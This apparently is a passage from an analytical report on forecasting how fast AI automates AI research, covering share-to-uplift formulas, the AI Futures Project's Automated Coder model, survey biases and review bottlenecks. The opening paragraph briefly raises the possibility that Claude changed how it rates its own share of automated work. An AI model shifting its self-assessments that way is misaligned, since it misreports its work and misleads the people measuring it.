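The 26% share is nearly impossible to extrapolate. Its odds grew at least 35-fold in six months, and the same rise again would take the share to 92% or more by February 2027. A forecast that assumes a constant doubling time gives at least 676% (own calculations). The share of work above a threshold can rise this fast when most of the work starts just below it, as it probably did here, but Claude could also have changed how it rates itself.

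### From a share to a speed-up

Forecasters of AI research usually care more about how much automation speeds up the research than about the share that is automated. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a group's work, so 2x means twice as fast. Under two strong assumptions, the share and the uplift can each be calculated from the other. The derivation below is this report's own.

Let f be the share of the work that AI has automated, measured by the hours it used to take people. Assume that automated work now takes no time and that the rest takes as long as before. A job that needed 100 hours then needs 100 × (1 − f), so

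uplift = 1/(1 − f)

Subtracting 1 from both sides gives

uplift − 1 = f/(1 − f)

The right-hand side is the odds of f, so if (uplift − 1) doubles at a steady rate, the odds do too. This gives a logistic forecast for f with a ceiling of 100%.

| Share automated | Hours left of 100 | Uplift | Uplift − 1 (the odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 1.25x | 0.25 |
| 50% | 50 | 2x | 1 |
| 75% | 25 | 4x | 3 |
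| 90% | 10 | 10x | 9 |
| 95% | 5 | 20x | 19 |
| 99% | 1 | 100x | 99 |

Like the odds, the uplift magnifies small errors near 100%. Going from 95% to 96% raises it from 20x to 25x.

OpenAI's 46% can't be used as f in the formula, because it covers only delegated tasks. If researchers delegated half of their work, measured in hours, and agents completed 46% of that half, f would be 23% and the uplift 1.3x. If explaining and checking each delegated task also took a tenth of the time the task used to take, the uplift would fall to 1.22x (own calculations, using invented rates).

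The formula can also convert an uplift into f, the share of work AI would have to do alone to produce that uplift if it helped with nothing else. An uplift of 2x could mean that AI does half of the work alone, or that it does none of it alone but halves the time every task takes. At Anthropic, a 26% share would give an uplift of 1.35x if AI helped with nothing else, but it helps with nearly everything.

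According to The Rundown AI, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. AP (2026) described this as developing AI around twice as fast as a year earlier. METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. If it explained all of it, the equivalent share of research automated would be 47%, with a range of 33% to 64% (own calculation). METR had no controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

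### A model that doubles the gain

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, centered its 2026 update on uplift. The group forecasts when there will be an Automated Coder, an AI so good at coding that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The simple version of its model has three inputs: the coding uplift today, the time (uplift − 1) takes to double, and the uplift at which the Automated Coder arrives. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, put these at 2x, 5 months and 20x. With those inputs, (uplift − 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Starting from mid-2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2028.

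| Months from the estimate | Uplift | Equivalent share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2x | 50% |
| 5 | 3x | 67% |
| 10 | 5x | 80% |
| 15 | 9x | 89% |
| 20 | 17x | 94% |
| 21 | 20x | 95% |

We calculated the shares from the formula above. The group describes the trend as exponential growth, but for the share it amounts to an ordinary logistic forecast. If the group had doubled the share itself, it would have gone from 50% to 100% in one step.

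| Changed input | Months to the Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Uplift today is 1.04x | 44 |
| Uplift today is 1.2x | 33 |
| Uplift today is 4x | 13 |
| The gain doubles every 3.5 months | 15 |
| The Automated Coder needs 32x | 25 |

Raising the threshold from 20x to 32x delays the date by less than four months (own calculations), although the threshold seems the most speculative of the three inputs. The estimate of today's uplift can move the date by years, because halving the gain always delays it by one doubling time and published estimates of the gain range from 0.04 to 3.

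An Automated Coder would not automate AI research as a whole. If coding took half of researchers' time and became 20 times faster, and nothing else changed, their research would go only 1.9 times as fast (own calculation).

### A ceiling above 100%

The AI Futures Project's full model treats the share of coding tasks that AI can do as a logistic function of AI capability, with a ceiling above 100%. The share therefore reaches 100% at a definite level of capability. The date when AI reaches any given share also depends on how quickly computing power and software improve.

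The group's reason is that, with a ceiling of exactly 100%, people would always be better than AI at some important coding tasks. It considers that unrealistic and expects AI to be able to do all of them eventually. A reader of the update raised a related problem, asking why any speed-up, however large, should convince a company to do without its programmers. At 20x, people still do 5% of the work under the simple formula. If that 5% is indispensable and AI can't do it at all, firing the programmers stops all the work, and the same is true at 100x. With a ceiling above 100%, the forecast has AI taking over the last 5% on a particular date.

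The next table shows the effect on the end date. Every curve starts at 50%, and the gain doubles every five months. The ceilings are invented.

| Ceiling | After 10 months | After 20 months | Uplift after 20 months | Reaches 95% | Reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 77% | 87% | 7.6x | Never | Never |
| 100% | 80% | 94% | 17x | Month 21 | Never |
| 105% | 81% | 97% | 39x | Month 18 | Month 23 |
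| 110% | 82% | 100% | No limit | Month 16 | Month 20 |

As with GitHub's share, forecasters can't tell from early data which ceiling is right. The four curves are within 5 points of each other after ten months, but after twenty months one gives an uplift of 7.6x and another has reached 100% (own calculations). The forecast date of full automation therefore depends heavily on what the forecaster believes about the last few tasks.

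With a ceiling above 100%, the gain's doubling time shrinks as the share approaches 100%, whereas with a ceiling of exactly 100% it stays constant. The full model's uplift stays finite because the model treats agents as a kind of labour with its own limits. In the model's median case, the uplift is 32x when the Automated Coder arrives.

The first version of AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because it assumed smaller speed-ups along the way. It relied on METR's time horizons. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), METR objected that one parameter, which describes whether the horizon trend speeds up, could move the date from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters instead of 33.

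The two groups disagree less than their dates suggest, because automating 99% of all AI research is much harder than automating 95% of coding. Even so, a rise from 50% in mid-2026 to 99% in 2032 would mean that the odds double about every 11 months, less than half as fast as in the simple model (own calculation).

The AI Futures Project estimated the arrival of the Automated Coder in three ways, based on uplift, time horizons and the revenue of the leading AI company, and got similar answers, which is mildly reassuring. But the group acknowledges that its existing views could have subconsciously biased its choice of inputs. One of its forecasters lowered the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%, because 70% felt too confident.

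### Do staff overstate the speed-up?

The two fastest estimates of growth in uplift come from surveys of Anthropic's staff, who reported an uplift of 1.25x with a model from September 2025 and 4x in April 2026. By the formula, the automated share rose from 20% to 75% in seven months. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the gain above 1x doubled every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because the model in the second survey, Claude Mythos Preview, was ahead of the long-term trend.

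Such answers are weak evidence. In its review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey's sample size, wording and coarse answer options, and noted that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to similar surveys. The surveys behind the 3.5 months also differed. The first figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, and the second is a geometric mean.

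METR's study of developers found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x. METR thinks these figures are too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound. He settled on 2x partly because another researcher privately estimated 1.7x for all AI research labour.

His other reply is that exaggeration affects the level more than the growth rate. Suppose staff always report four times the true gain. Then the true uplift in April was 1.75x, the gain still doubles every two months, and correcting the level sets the forecast back two doublings, or ten months at his preferred pace. If staff didn't exaggerate in the first survey but exaggerated fourfold in the second, the true gain still tripled between them, doubling about every 4.4 months (own calculations). So the surveys could be badly wrong without ruling out the simple model's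 5-month doubling time, though 4x seems much too high as a current level.

Records of finished work avoid relying on self-reports. Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long each merged pull request to OpenAI's public Codex project would have taken an engineer without AI. Among 41 core contributors, 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026 produced more than 24 hours' worth of such work, up from 2% a year earlier and about 1% in late 2025. Nobody can do that much work in a day unaided, so AI must have made some difference if the estimates are right. The estimates are rough, though, and on a typical pull request the highest was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI treats the result as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less, or built something else.

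### When the work waits for a person

The formula 1/(1 − f) assumes that the remaining work takes as long as before. That work can take longer, because somebody has to review what the agents produce.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through three generations of AI tools, the last being autonomous agents. With all three, developers made 180% more commits, but the number of projects rose by 50% and the number of releases by only 30%. Four app marketplaces had somewhat more new apps, but total app use did not increase.

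Demirer and colleagues summarise this with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, they must be used in fixed proportions, like a car's body and its engine. The standard formula in economics, with equal weights and an elasticity of 0.25, is

output = (½ × A^(−3) + ½ × H^(−3))^(−1/3)

Here A and H are AI and human effort relative to their starting levels, and the −3 is 1 − 1/0.25. If human effort stays at 1, output rises by 24% when AI effort rises to 2.8, to match the extra commits, and by 26% when AI effort is unlimited (own calculations). A forecaster who extrapolated the share of code written by AI would miss this limit, because that share keeps rising towards 100% while output hardly changes.

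*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found a similar gap inside companies. It compared about 700 firms that adopted AI tools at different times, using records up to March 2026. Coding agents raised lines of code written by 30% and pull requests by 23%. The effect on completed work was small and statistically insignificant, and the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and more changes needed revision. An uplift of 1.12x corresponds to an automated share of 11%, and an uplift of 1.3x corresponds to 23%.

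The same thing seems to have happened at Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint there. If 80% of the code were 80% of the work, the formula would give 5x.

One of two decent replies is that people can move to other work. The economic formula above holds human effort fixed, while 1/(1 − f) lets programmers spend the hours they save on review or design. Suppose coding took half of everyone's time and the other half had to keep pace with it. If AI then did all the coding, output would double once people had moved to the other work. Commenters on a post by Kwa, a METR researcher, about Anthropic's rising code output concluded that code output can't more than double if the other work is a strict bottleneck, unless some of the extra code is of little use. Ordinary firms may need years to reorganise in this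 way, but an AI company with a strong motive may need less time.

The other reply is that agents can learn to review, which would make review one more task on the way to 100%. A forecaster at the AI Futures Project argues that bottlenecks have already held back past uplift, so the trend includes their effect. He concedes that the trend could slow if trustworthiness improves more slowly than technical skill. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' time, which is a good reason to watch the 25% on inference code more closely than the 46%. If a company requires people to review everything, and review used to take a tenth of the work, the uplift can't exceed 10x, so it can't reach the simple model's 20x.

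### New work and the denominator

Automation also changes which tasks exist. *Four views of AI automation* points out that AI can be trained to do tasks that people never did, so it isn't obvious whether such work belongs in the total.

In a hypothetical example, a laboratory has 100 hours of work and AI does 50 of them, so the share is 50%. Cheap agents then make it worthwhile to run extra experiments that would have taken people another 100 hours, and AI does all of them. The share rises to 75% (150 of 200 hours), and the formula gives a 4x speedup. But the original work is still only twice as fast, and the extra experiments may be worth far less per hour than the original work. If the agents instead create 25 hours of new checking for people and no extra experiments, the share falls from 50% to 40% (50 of 125 hours).

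OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October. Counted as labour, that would be 85% of all the hours worked (own calculation). But this figure can be far from the share of people's former work that agents now do, because an agent may spend hours on failed attempts or on experiments that nobody would have run by hand.

A forecaster can avoid the problem by fixing the list of tasks, much as statisticians fix a basket of goods to measure prices. Epoch AI has drafted a list of more than sixty AI research tasks and suggested extrapolating the fraction that AI automates. It rates each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it, a scale that Anthropic's index also uses. A fixed list gives a clean trend, but it gradually becomes a worse description of what researchers do. In a few years, AI could do 95% of the tasks on a 2026 list while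 people spend most of their time on tasks that aren't on it.
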